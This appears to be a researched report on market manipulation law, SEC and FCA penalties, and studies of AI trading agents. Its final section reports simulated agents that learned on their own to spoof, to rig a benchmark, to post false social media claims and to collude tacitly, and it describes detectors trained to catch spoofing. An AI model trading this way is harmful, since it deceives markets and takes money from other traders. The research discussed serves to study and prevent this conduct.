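Winterflood was a London market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell particular shares. The Court of Appeal's *Winterflood Securities Ltd & Ors v The Financial Services Authority* (2010) describes Winterflood's part in a scheme to inflate the share price of Fundamental-E Investments, a small company.

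The scheme's organizer, Simon Eagle, acquired a stockbroking firm and used its clients' accounts to buy the shares. Many of these clients could not afford them, so the broker bought shares for one client on credit, then sold them through the same market maker to another client by the time payment was due. This could continue only while the price kept rising. There were more than 260 of these rollovers, and Winterflood executed most of them. The shares rose from about 2.5p in May 2003 to 11.75p in July 2004, then collapsed, leaving the broker with more than £9 million of debt that neither it nor its clients could pay.

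The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined Winterflood £4 million and two of its traders a total of £250,000. The firm and the traders argued that the FSA's own code of conduct required an "actuating purpose", meaning that a wish to mislead or distort the market had motivated them. The FSA accepted that it could not prove such a purpose. The firm and the traders accepted that they would lose if the code did not require one, so the only question was whether it did.

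The court started with the statute, which defined market abuse by the likely effect of behavior on a "regular user" of the market, a reasonable person who often trades there. The court called this test "wholly objective". The code said that trading for the purpose of distorting a price was abuse. The court refused to infer from this that trading without that purpose was always allowed, because the FSA had labeled safe harbors as such where it wanted to create them.

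Purpose still mattered under the code. An artificial trade could be acceptable if a regular user would see a legitimate commercial rationale for it, and a trade meant to move the price would not normally have one. Proof of a bad purpose could therefore defeat this excuse, but the lack of a bad purpose was not enough to establish it.

The judgment is weaker authority for punishing an innocent malfunction. The old statute also required a regular user to think that the firm had fallen below the standard of behavior reasonably expected of it. Article 12(1)(a) doesn't require this, so it looks stricter. Winterflood's traders also had reasons to be suspicious. They often arranged deals with Eagle on unrecorded phone lines before making the trades on recorded ones. *FSA Wins Winterflood market abuse case* reports that the firm made £900,000 from the shares, its most profitable stock at the time,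 and that the regulator thought the firm should have flagged the trades as unusual.

### Systems that learn to mislead

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), published in April by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), describes how an algorithm could start spoofing without a human choosing or suggesting the strategy. A self-learning algorithm used to sell an asset may learn by trial and error that placing buy orders attracts other buyers and improves the price it gets. It does not assess whether those orders are misleading.

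Several algorithms can also keep prices high without communicating. If each learns that cutting its price only leads rivals to do the same, all of them may stop competing aggressively. Economists call this tacit collusion. The AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), which announced the report, says that such patterns can arise even if the parties neither consulted each other nor intended to coordinate.

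Article 12 applies more easily to the spoofing example, because the buy orders send the same false signal whether a trader or a training process produced them. For tacit collusion, a regulator would probably have to argue that prices were artificial, which means estimating what they would have been with more competition. It would also have to decide which firm was responsible when each firm's orders looked ordinary on their own. Article 12's example of traders who jointly dominate a market refers to "persons acting in collaboration", which may not cover firms that never communicated.

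The AFM calls its study exploratory, and its account of learned spoofing is an illustration, not a case it has prosecuted. It also says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. It still holds that market participants remain "fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems", however complex those systems are. The AFM suggests that every agent able to send or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it, and that any agent created by such an agent should inherit its regulatory status.

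Manipulators could also target the information that trading systems read. In April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted a false report of a pause in US tariffs, and the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes. MAR already covers knowingly or carelessly spreading false information. The AFM thinks authorities may need to reinterpret "any other behaviour" to make sure it also covers tampering with the data behind a model.

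### Who answers, and who would notice

Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a University of Hamburg doctoral dissertation, is less confident that the European rules are adequate. Azzutti argues that trading agents can learn to manipulate markets "regardless of specific human intent", that the prohibitions remain uncertain, and that the system of liability and enforcement is too fragmented.

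The text of Article 12 supports the complaint about fragmentation. When a company manipulates a market, the rule also applies to the individuals who "participate in the decision", but only in accordance with national law. An AI agent may decide to place a particular order without anyone at the firm participating in that decision. Courts in some countries might count the decision to deploy the agent as participation, while courts in others might not. The problem is smaller for the trading firm, since the orders are its own, than for managers and for outside companies that supplied the model.

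Azzutti's other main criticism is that supervisors are poorly equipped to detect manipulation. They depend on trading venues for help, have trouble getting data, and lack a system for watching several markets together. An agent could place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another, and each supervisor would see only half the pattern.

The EU has since begun to address this. A&O Shearman's *EC proposes MAR amendments on market manipulation indicators* describes a new mechanism that lets national authorities exchange order data, with a deadline of June 5, 2026 for shares and two years later for bonds and futures. The Commission's list for shares covers four trading venues and took effect only in August. Sharing data should help authorities find cross-border patterns, but it falls short of the EU-wide surveillance that Azzutti recommends.

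### Deciding which effects are illegitimate

Under the effects test, a regulator does not have to prove what Coscia or Winterflood's traders wanted, but it still has to explain what was wrong with their orders. Ordinary trading could produce the warning signs in the regulation's annex, which include a large share of trading volume and quick price reversals. A pension fund that sells a large holding may push the price down and account for much of the day's trading, and a market maker may cancel most of its quotes when prices move. The European Union therefore cautions that these signs do not necessarily amount to manipulation "in themselves".

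Unlike a spoofer, the pension fund wants to sell, so its orders are a true signal of supply even though they move the price. Whether a signal is false can therefore depend on what the trader wanted, although the test does not require a wish to deceive. What the trader wanted is easy to settle after a simple bug, because nobody at the firm wanted the trades. With an AI agent, a regulator might have to judge from the agent's behavior whether it was willing to have its orders filled or was using them only to influence other traders.

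Judging a price "artificial" also requires a normal price to compare it with, which is hard to find if most traders in a market are systems that have learned from one another's prices. National authorities can settle some of these questions in advance by accepting particular practices, but ordinary trading does not go through that procedure. Regulators and courts have to decide case by case, usually after the trading has happened.

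## How intent and harm set the size of a sanction

Software defects and misconduct can both lead to a civil penalty under the US Securities Exchange Act, but the maximum for each violation is five times as high for a firm that acted fraudulently or recklessly as for one that made an honest mistake. It is ten times as high if the misconduct also caused or risked serious losses. In practice the gap can shrink or even reverse, because the SEC has a lot of freedom in how it counts violations.

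### Three tiers

In 1990, Congress gave the SEC a general power to seek civil penalties. The U.S. Code's *Civil remedies in administrative proceedings* covers cases that the SEC decides itself, and *Investigations and actions* covers lawsuits in federal court. Both set three tiers of penalties.

The first tier covers any violation. To reach the second, the SEC must show that the violation involved "fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement". The third tier requires all of that plus substantial losses to other people, or a significant risk of them. In the cases it decides itself, the SEC can also reach the third tier by showing that the violator made a substantial gain.

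Suppose a broker runs a trading program for 20 days without the order limits that the Market Access Rule requires, and the SEC counts one violation per day. If nobody had noticed that the limits were off, the case belongs in the first tier. If the head of trading knew and left them off, it belongs in the second. If the program could also have caused heavy losses for other traders, it belongs in the third, even if no loss followed. The table shows the penalty for each version, using the amounts in the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025).

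| Tier | What the SEC must show | Maximum per violation, individual | Maximum per violation, firm | 20 violations by a firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any violation | $11,823 | $118,225 | $2,364,500 |
| Second | Fraud, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule | $118,225 | $591,127 | $11,822,540 |
| Third | The same, plus substantial loss, risk of loss or (in the SEC's own proceedings) gain | $236,451 | $1,182,251 | $23,645,020 |

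These amounts apply to violations after November 2, 2015. The SEC normally raises them every January. The formula uses the previous October's consumer price index, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce that figure in 2025 because government funding lapsed. The SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026), published in July, therefore left the 2025 amounts in force.

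Harm raises the tier only if the SEC has also shown a culpable state of mind, in which case it doubles the maximum penalty. A violation caused by a bug stays in the first tier if nobody at the firm was reckless, even if other investors lost large sums. Manipulating the market with false orders is a second-tier violation even if nobody else loses money.

The second tier also covers reckless disregard of a requirement, even without fraud. The head of trading in the example deceived nobody, and the duty the broker breached is still a control-based one. A firm that knowingly leaves its safeguards broken can therefore face the same maximum per violation as one that cheats its customers.

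In federal court, the maximum in every tier is the amount in the table or the violator's gross gain, whichever is greater, so even an innocent violation can carry a high maximum if the gain was large. The actual penalty can be much lower. The SEC alleged that Elon Musk saved at least $150 million by reporting too late that he had bought more than 5 percent of Twitter. If that saving counts as a gain, the maximum for a single first-tier violation would have been at least $150 million. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Musk's trust settled the case for $1.5 million.

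### How many violations?

The law sets the maximum penalty for each "act or omission" in the SEC's own proceedings and for each "violation" in court, but these sections give no general method for counting either. Congress did write a rule for one situation, making each day a separate offense when someone keeps failing to comply with an SEC cease-and-desist order.

In the example, the SEC could count the broker's failure to have limits as one violation, with a first-tier maximum of $118,225. It could instead count one violation for each of the 20 days, which would raise the maximum to about $2.4 million. If the program sent 1,000 orders a day, the SEC could also try to count each of the 20,000 unchecked orders, for a maximum of about $2.4 billion. A reckless broker in the third tier would face a maximum of under $1.2 million if the SEC treated its conduct as a single violation. The maximum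 per violation in the highest tier is only ten times that in the lowest, so counting more than ten times as many violations outweighs the difference in fault.

Software makes this worse because it can repeat one mistake millions of times. Citadel Securities mismarked millions of orders because of a single coding error. At the current first-tier maximum, the penalty for a million violations would be about $118 billion. The firm paid $7 million, so the statutory maximum plainly had no influence on the amount.

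Knight's penalty suggests how a count of violations can work in the other direction. The first-tier maximum for a firm was $75,000 per violation at the time, so a $12 million penalty required at least 160 violations. The SEC did not publish a count, and it listed far fewer than 160 breached provisions. But Knight had lacked adequate controls for more than a year, so counting one violation per trading day would have given well over 160. Only 17 violations would have been needed at the third-tier maximum, but the SEC did not accuse Knight of the recklessness required for that tier.

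Because the ceilings are often so high, the SEC's discretion matters more. In its own proceedings, the agency must find that a penalty is in the public interest. The U.S. Code lets it consider whether the violation involved fraud or recklessness, how much it harmed others, and whether anyone was unjustly enriched, after allowing for any money already repaid. The agency can also consider the firm's record, the need for deterrence and "such other matters as justice may require". Harm can therefore raise the penalty for an honest mistake, but only up to the first-tier maximum. A firm can also present evidence that it cannot pay.

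No formula converts these considerations into a penalty amount. Slovick and Lieberman (2026) argue in *How SEC Civil Penalties Became Arbitrary* that the SEC has more discretion over civil penalties than over any of its other remedies. The uneven penalties for software errors described earlier are consistent with that view, though negotiation also affects them.

### Who benefits from the violation, and who pays the penalty

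When a public company pays a penalty, its shareholders bear the loss, and they may be the people the violation hurt. The SEC (2006) tried to address this problem in a statement on corporate penalties. It issued the statement alongside settlements with the software company McAfee, which paid a penalty, and Applix, which did not.

The statement's two main considerations are whether the company benefited directly from the violation, for example through higher revenue or lower costs, and whether a penalty would compensate injured shareholders or hurt them further. Since 2002, the SEC has been able to put penalties into a fund for victims, which makes a penalty easier to justify when such a fund is practical.

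Intent is one of several additional factors. The SEC said that a penalty is most appropriate when fraudulent intent is obvious, and less likely when the violation was not deliberate. Harm to innocent people and widespread complicity within the company also favor a penalty. So does a violation that is hard to detect, because offenders who expect to escape notice need a stronger deterrent. Fixing the problem and cooperating can weigh against a penalty.

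Most of these factors would have favored leniency toward Knight, which had cooperated and had lost heavily on trades that nobody intended. The need for deterrence weighed against it, since many brokers depend on similar routers. The SEC wrote the statement with public companies' shareholders in mind and did not say whether the statement had guided its decision on Knight, a broker owned by a public company. The $12 million penalty shows, at least, that a firm can receive a substantial sanction for a violation it neither intended nor benefited from.

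The statement became more important in February 2026, when the SEC's enforcement division revised its manual for the first time since 2017 and incorporated the statement's framework. Gibson Dunn's *SEC’s Division of Enforcement Updates Its Enforcement Manual* (2026) explains that under the revised manual, staff may recommend a reduced penalty, or none, for a firm that polices itself, reports its own violations, repairs the damage or helps the investigation. A firm gets credit for reporting itself only if it comes forward before the staff learn of the misconduct from another source. It must also do more than comply with subpoenas, for instance by identifying key documents or summarizing its own investigation.

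Cooperation can outweigh both intent and harm. McGuireWoods' *SEC Enforcement Speaks in 2026* (2026) describes a public company that had concealed a banned executive's role in its management, hidden related-party transactions and reported fraudulent figures. It then replaced senior managers, hired more accountants and rebuilt its disclosure procedures. In December 2025 the SEC settled with the company and imposed no penalty on it. Four months earlier, MUFG had paid $9.8 million for breaching brokers' capital rules in a case without fraud.

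A firm that finds a bug thus has a strong reason to fix it quickly and tell the SEC. But the size of the reward is hard to predict because, as Gibson Dunn notes, the SEC has not put numbers on its cooperation credit, unlike the CFTC and the Department of Justice.

### Taking away the profit

Disgorgement depends on the wrongdoer's gain, not on investors' losses. Cadigan and colleagues describe how the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Sripetch v. SEC* resolved a disagreement among federal appeals courts. The court in New York had required proof of financial loss, while two others had not.

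This makes disgorgement a poor tool against malfunctions like Knight's and Goldman's, which produced no profit. If a faulty program broke a rule and happened to make money, disgorgement might be available without proof that anyone had meant to profit, provided the gain came from interfering with someone's legally protected interests.

Intent affects how long the SEC has to claim disgorgement. It normally has five years from the last violation, but ten if the rule violated requires scienter. The longer period matters for schemes like Athena's, where the SEC brought its case almost five years after the trading ended.

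### The British method

Britain's FCA follows five published steps, which it sets out in its Decision Procedure and Penalties manual. For a firm, they work as follows:

1. The FCA removes any financial benefit that came directly from the breach.
2. It chooses a figure for seriousness, usually 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the firm's revenue from the relevant business.
3. It adjusts the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors, such as the firm's record and cooperation.
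4. It can increase the figure if the result would be too small to deter the firm or others.
5. It takes up to 30 percent off the penalty, though not off the benefit removed in the first step, if the firm settles early.

Intent and harm both matter mainly at the second step. A deliberate or reckless breach points toward the top two levels, and a negligent or inadvertent one toward the lower three. Significant losses to consumers also point toward the top two, as do serious or systemic weaknesses in a firm's controls. Harm can therefore count toward a higher level without proof of a guilty state of mind, which the US tiers require before harm counts.

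For a business with £100 million in relevant revenue, the fine would start at £5 million for a breach set at 5 percent and £15 million for one set at 15 percent. With the full settlement discount and no other adjustments, those fines would fall to £3.5 million and £10.5 million. After a Citigroup trader's typing error, the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, which would have been close to £40 million without the discount.

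The FCA largely avoids the counting problem because it starts from revenue, not the number of bad orders. The drawback is that the same bug costs a large firm more than a small one, even if it does the same damage. The FCA also has to choose the level, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

### Fraud penalties and juries

An allegation of fraud can also change who decides the case. The SEC could once seek fraud penalties before its own administrative judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided on June 27, 2024, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the agency must seek such penalties in federal court, where the defendant has a right to a jury. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds The Seventh Amendment Entitles A Defendant To A Jury* (2024) quotes the majority's reasoning that a claim modeled on traditional fraud, with a penalty attached, is "a common law suit in all but name".

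The Jarkesy decision had a modest immediate effect on the SEC. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC’s Ability* reports that the agency had already taken almost all its contested cases to federal court since 2018. Firms can still settle without a jury because they agree to the order.

It is less clear whether a firm that contests a penalty for a defect has a right to a jury. The duty to keep order limits does not obviously derive from common-law fraud, so the SEC could argue that a Market Access Rule case does not need one. A firm could reply that the penalty is a punishment, whatever the rule. Morgan Lewis reported in its roundup for January 2026 that several cases were testing how far *Jarkesy* extends. Disgorgement might eventually raise the same question. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without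 Proving Investor Loss*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately in *Sripetch* to ask whether disgorgement now carries a right to a jury.

### The SEC's turn toward fraud and harm

The SEC has changed which cases it prioritizes, although the tiers remain the same. In its fiscal 2025 results, published in April, the SEC (2026) criticized its previous leadership for bringing 95 cases, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that failed to keep business messages employees had sent on unapproved channels. It said that these cases, and a small number about crypto registration and the definition of a dealer, had identified "no direct investor harm".

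The average penalty in the 95 cases was about $24 million, twice what Knight paid. That is hard to defend if penalties are supposed to reflect harm. Firms had reasons to pay anyway. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Litigation Enforcement Should Give Firms Their Day in Court* notes that none of them challenged the agency's theory before a judge, though many lawyers doubted that a court would have imposed such large penalties.

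A lack of harm is an argument for giving a case lower priority or imposing a smaller penalty, but it does not make the conduct lawful. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, describe a later case against Arete Wealth Management in which a federal judge let similar claims proceed. The defendants cited industry practice and criticism of the rule by some SEC commissioners, but the judge answered that "as of now, the rules say what they say".

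In fiscal 2026, its first full year under Chairman Paul Atkins, the SEC filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained $343 million in civil penalties, plus $752 million in disgorgement and interest (SEC, 2026). Two-thirds of its standalone actions charged at least one individual.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 303 | 235 |
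| Civil penalties | $7.2 billion, or about $1.3 billion with adjustments | $343 million |

The adjusted penalty figure for 2025 comes from Gibson Dunn, which left out the huge Stanford International Bank case and some other amounts. By that measure, penalties fell by about three-quarters, while standalone actions fell by a little over a fifth. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the policy change, because the previous leadership filed an unusually large number of cases just before the January 2025 presidential inauguration. Fraud cases can also take two years or more to develop, so the current leadership's investigations may not yet appear in the totals.

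In March 2026, commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the enforcement division was pursuing those who cause harm "or have a high probability of causing harm", as Nicodemus (2026) reported. By that standard, the division could bring a case over dangerously weak safeguards before they have caused any harm.

BakerHostetler's *The SEC Division Of Enforcement* (2026) reports that in February Margaret Ryan, then the director of enforcement, said many breaches of the rules on records, controls and brokers' finances should not lead to a case. But she saw a "middle ground" where a firm has not committed fraud, yet its compliance failures endanger investors or the market.

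Sam Waldon, who led the division temporarily after Ryan left in March, gave a more practical test. He contrasted a firm that makes an honest mistake, recognizes it and fixes it with one that makes several, denies them or covers them up. McGuireWoods lists the other circumstances that officials said might justify a case without fraud:

- The failure put investors or the market at risk and brought the firm a material benefit.
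- It damaged the fairness or liquidity of the market.
- The firm had broken securities laws before.
- The practice was common across the industry.

If a firm has already fixed the problem to the SEC examiners' satisfaction, the enforcement staff may see little point in investigating further. Citadel Securities would have had a good argument under Waldon's test because it fixed its error quickly and gained nothing from it. NYSE's failed auctions fit the middle ground more easily because they disrupted trading in more than 2,800 stocks. Officials discussed the NYSE case as an example of their work.

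### Virtu and the value of a preventive rule

The SEC's settlement with Virtu Americas shows what the agency may do when a case includes both a fraud claim and a controls claim. Virtu is a broker that trades for large institutions and also for itself, so its traders could profit from knowing what customers were about to buy or sell. Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act requires brokers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of such information.

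In *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the SEC alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 Virtu had no adequate safeguards to stop its traders from looking up customers' orders in its main and backup databases. The exposed details included the customer's name, the security and whether the customer was buying or selling. The SEC also accused the broker and its parent company of negligence-based fraud for telling customers that barriers protected this information.

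In August 2024, a judge refused to dismiss either set of claims. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that the SEC nevertheless dropped the fraud claims when it settled in December 2025. The broker paid $2.5 million for violating section 15(g), without admitting the allegations. The SEC did not say how many violations it counted, but it would take at least 22 to reach that amount at the first-tier maximum per violation.

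The SEC gave up its fraud claims against Virtu and kept the one about safeguards, which at first seems to contradict a policy of putting fraud first. The safeguards claim was probably safer to settle on because it did not require the SEC to prove that anyone had misled customers. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) advises other firms that weak controls over material nonpublic information can bring enforcement even without evidence that anyone misused it.

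The case is weaker evidence of which lawsuits the current SEC would start, because the previous leadership filed it in 2023. By the time Atkins took over, the agency had to choose between settling, dropping the case and going to trial. It may have settled for the controls claim alone because it believed in preventive rules, doubted its fraud case or wanted to finish an old dispute.

Critics think the SEC has gone too far in asking for evidence of harm. Schiffrin (2026), director of securities policy at the advocacy group Better Markets, told Congress in February that the agency "now exists to protect the financial industry". Hodgkins's reply in November was narrower and was based on the agency's long record of enforcing preventive rules.

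Hodgkins' point is easier to assess than Schiffrin's, and Knight's case supports it. The gaps in Knight's controls harmed nobody at first, so a policy that required direct harm would have kept the SEC from sanctioning the firm until the accident on the morning of August 1, 2012. The rule existed to prevent such accidents, and firms have less reason to prepare for one if the regulator enforces the rule only afterward.

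The SEC responds that its examiners can get firms to fix weaknesses without a penalty. This is cheaper and often faster, and it spares firms from paying millions for harmless technical errors. It works less well if a firm ignores the examiners, as OTC Link did for years. The SEC's current leadership eventually penalized that firm, even though no investor losses were reported.

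## Trading agents that break rules without being told to

Every penalty described so far followed from someone making a mistake, neglecting a safeguard or cheating. Researchers have also tested whether a trading program can learn to break the law when its developers ask only for profit. In simulated markets, programs have learned to spoof, to distort a benchmark price and to keep profits high alongside their rivals, all without being told to. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, so how far it applies to real exchanges depends on what the researchers built into each simulation.

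Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor the actions that bring the most reward over time. The developers choose the reward and the available actions, but the program finds the strategy itself.

### A trader that discovered spoofing

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) let a simulated trader choose between honest orders and predefined spoofing actions. The model could show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether a program would come up with it on its own.

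Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, left the program to assemble the strategy from ordinary orders. The simulated stock market had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred placed roughly random orders, and 500 compared the market price with their own estimate of the stock's value. The other ten were fast traders that predicted price moves from the waiting orders, which made them obvious targets for a spoofer.

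Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed large buy orders just below the market price, and waited for other traders to bid the price up. Then it sold its shares and canceled the orders. Byrd used records of the program's behavior to train a detector that scores a trader's last twenty order messages from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 1 (spoofing).

A trading agent that learned from rewards then replaced the spoofer. It could buy at the going price, sell, do nothing, place a buy order slightly below the market price, or refresh or cancel its waiting orders. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

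| Trader | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Average daily result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trader with fixed rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learning trader without waiting orders or cancellations | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learning trader (profits shown for the largest orders tested) | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learning trader with a changed reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
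| Learning trader steered away from suspicious actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted trader scored close to the 0.842 of a fixed spoofing policy that Byrd ran for comparison. Its average daily profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000, depending on the size of its waiting orders, and most of the money came from the fast traders.

Byrd then tried two remedies. One multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The other didn't change the reward but made the program less likely to choose any action that would make its recent history look like spoofing. Both cut the detector's score by about 90% or more and left the program with roughly a third of its former profit.

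Byrd concludes that the steered traders had learned to profit without spoofing, but the data in the table does not establish this. The steered traders earned about forty times as much as the honest trader, and the fast traders still lost about fifty times as much to them as to the honest trader. The steered traders may have found a legitimate strategy that the simpler honest trader could not use, or a milder form of spoofing that the detector, trained on one hand-written example, did not recognize. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behavior that the detector recognizes.

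The experiment shows that a program whose only goal is profit can end up spoofing if it can cancel orders and some other traders react to those orders. Both conditions hold on real exchanges. But Byrd's fast traders followed fixed rules and kept losing money, while a real firm that lost that much would change its program or leave the market.

### Losing on trades to win on a contract

In another early project, Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg, Michael Barr and Michael Wellman studied a trader who held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark. The benchmark was the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by the number of shares in each. Suppose a firm has agreed to sell a million shares at that average. If it can raise the average by five cents by buying shares at inflated prices, it earns an extra $50,000 on the contract, which more than covers a $10,000 loss on the purchases.

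*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) compares simple manipulative strategies with ones that a program developed through reinforcement learning. The program's only goal was combined profit from its trades and a contract tied to the benchmark. It learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the benchmark, because the contract gained more than the trades lost.

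Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, reports that programs trained with two quite different methods both learned this strategy. One method chose from a fixed list of actions and the other from a continuous range, so the result does not depend on a quirk of one algorithm. Rauterberg thinks the strategy would plausibly be unlawful manipulation if a person adopted it intentionally. It closely resembles Athena's, but the developers of these programs had asked only for profit.

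The other traders in the simulated market gained overall, because one trader was willing to trade with them at bad prices. The people on the other side of the benchmark contracts lost, and they might not have been trading in that market. The traders best placed to notice the strange trades therefore had little reason to report them.

This set-up is realistic in one important respect, since contracts worth trillions of dollars depend on benchmarks calculated from market trades. But the background traders were simple programs, and moving an average in a busy market could cost more than the contract is worth. The researchers also gave the program the contract. A real firm would know that it held a large benchmark contract while its program traded in the same market, and a careful firm would recognize the incentive to manipulate the benchmark.

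### Small purchases and one large sale

Later researchers asked how easily a program could find such strategies, and whether it could influence prices in other ways. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market in which an order's lasting effect on the price grows much more slowly than the order's size. If buying one share raises the price by one unit, buying twenty shares one at a time raises it by twenty units, but selling all twenty at once lowers it by only about 1.35. A trader can therefore profit by pushing the price up with many small purchases and then selling everything in one large order, as long as the immediate discount on that order is not too big.

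The learning program was given only the time, the price and how many shares it held. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for twenty steps and sell everything on the last one. At an intermediate level of volatility, it made a small but statistically significant profit. It did better than a conventional program that was given the correct formula for price effects but had to estimate its parameters, even when that program had ten times as much data. A firm could therefore acquire a manipulative strategy without anyone working out how its orders move prices.

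However, the result is weak evidence about real markets. When Tsaknaki and colleagues used a volatility estimated from Microsoft's share price, neither the learning program nor a calculation with perfect knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit. The trader had to end each round with no shares, and prices had no trend to predict, so moving the price was the only possible source of profit. The reward also included a direct credit for buying, and when the researchers reversed the sign of that credit, the program learned to sell first.

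### A trader that could post on social media

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning trader a way to affect prices through social media posts. The simulation replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. About every thirty seconds, the trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number between −1 and 1. The software turned that number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and told a language model to write a post about the stock in that mood. About once a minute, a second program read a sample of recent posts and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

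The learning trader's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the second number did. When its posts reached the other program, its average daily profit rose by about 50 percent, from roughly $530 to $800. Byrd concludes that it had learned to post in whatever mood would make the other program trade to the learning trader's advantage. Some posts also contained false information, such as a claim that traders had sold 10,000 shares within minutes.

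The size of the effect is uncertain. For most of the stocks, daily results typically varied by well over $1,000 in either direction, so some of the gain could be chance. The gain may also be smaller on new data, because Byrd measured it on the same hour of data that the trader had trained on. In a preliminary test without the other program, the trader made more than $500 a day on data it had trained on, but only about $20 on a later half hour. The program that read the posts could not learn, so it kept trading on a feed that lost it money. People fall for false posts too, as the 2025 tariff rumor showed, but they may stop believing an account that often misleads them.

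A firm that ran such a system might be liable in the EU simply because it should have known that language models invent facts, whereas Rule 10b-5 in the US would require at least recklessness.

### Two ways to collude without an agreement

Traders can also take money from the rest of the market by competing less. When two traders both know that a share is worth more than its price, the more they buy, the faster the price rises and the less they earn on each share, so both would earn more if both held back. In a standard model, two traders in a cartel would each trade about a quarter less than if they competed, and earn 12.5 percent more. But each could earn even more by trading more while the other held back, so the cartel can last only if something stops them from cheating.

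Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that learning-based trading agents can sustain collusive profits without agreement or communication. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes the two mechanisms behind that finding.

The first is a trigger strategy, which works when other people do little random trading, because the price then shows whether a rival has traded more than usual. Each program trades cautiously as long as the other does, but responds to aggressive trading in kind. That makes it unprofitable to trade aggressively first, so both programs remain cautious.

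The second is a learning error that Dou, Goldstein and Ji call over-pruning bias, which appears when there is a lot of random trading. Suppose an aggressive order earns $120 on average and a cautious one earns $100, but other people's trades can change the aggressive order's result by hundreds of dollars. After a few unlucky losses, the program rates the aggressive order below the cautious one and stops using it, so it never gets the results that would correct the rating. If both programs make this mistake, both trade cautiously and earn high profits, though neither would punish the other for trading aggressively.

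Tran and Yu devised a test to tell these mechanisms apart. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. In one trading market, the learning programs had moved 86 percent of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading, but the rival did not react to the cheating, which was profitable. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed how the programs updated their estimates of orders they had not placed. With less random trading, the rival responded weakly, but cheating was still profitable.

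Their results therefore support the learning error as the explanation more strongly than the trigger strategy, at least in trading. In a separate game where firms set product prices, the same kind of program did punish cheaters enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The distinction affects the remedy. Developers may be able to correct a learning error by changing the training method. If the programs instead punish cheating, a regulator would have to weaken the punishment or make cheating harder for them to detect. The people who trade with the programs can lose the same amount in either case.

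### Language models that keep prices high

Many newer agents run on large language models instead of the small, specialized programs in the early experiments. In their pricing game, Tran and Yu trained small language models against different rivals and found that the rival largely determined what they learned:

- Against copies of itself, a model learned to add a fixed markup and ignored what the other copy did. Prices settled near the competitive level.
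- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, because any cut would come back to hurt it. It did not learn to punish cuts by others.
- Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

The researchers then paired trained models with copies of themselves. Models trained against the copying rival earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, and so did many of those trained against the undercutting rival. A supervisor who looked only at prices and profits could not have told these models apart. But only the models that had learned to match price cuts could make undercutting unprofitable. They did so in four of nine training runs, and even then small cuts remained profitable.

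Nobody had trained these models to form a cartel. The ones that could enforce high prices had learned only to deal with a rival that cheated, and they began enforcing high prices when they competed against copies of themselves. Something similar could happen if competing firms bought the same model from one supplier, although the experiment does not show how often it would.

Tran and Yu also tested language models without this extra training. In the trading market, these models earned no more than competitive profits. In the pricing game, only one of nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, consistently punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Others sometimes set high prices simply because they followed a crude rule, such as choosing a price that looked reasonable in the currency they saw. The models that Tran and Yu trained were far smaller than the leading commercial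 ones, so larger models with longer training might behave differently.

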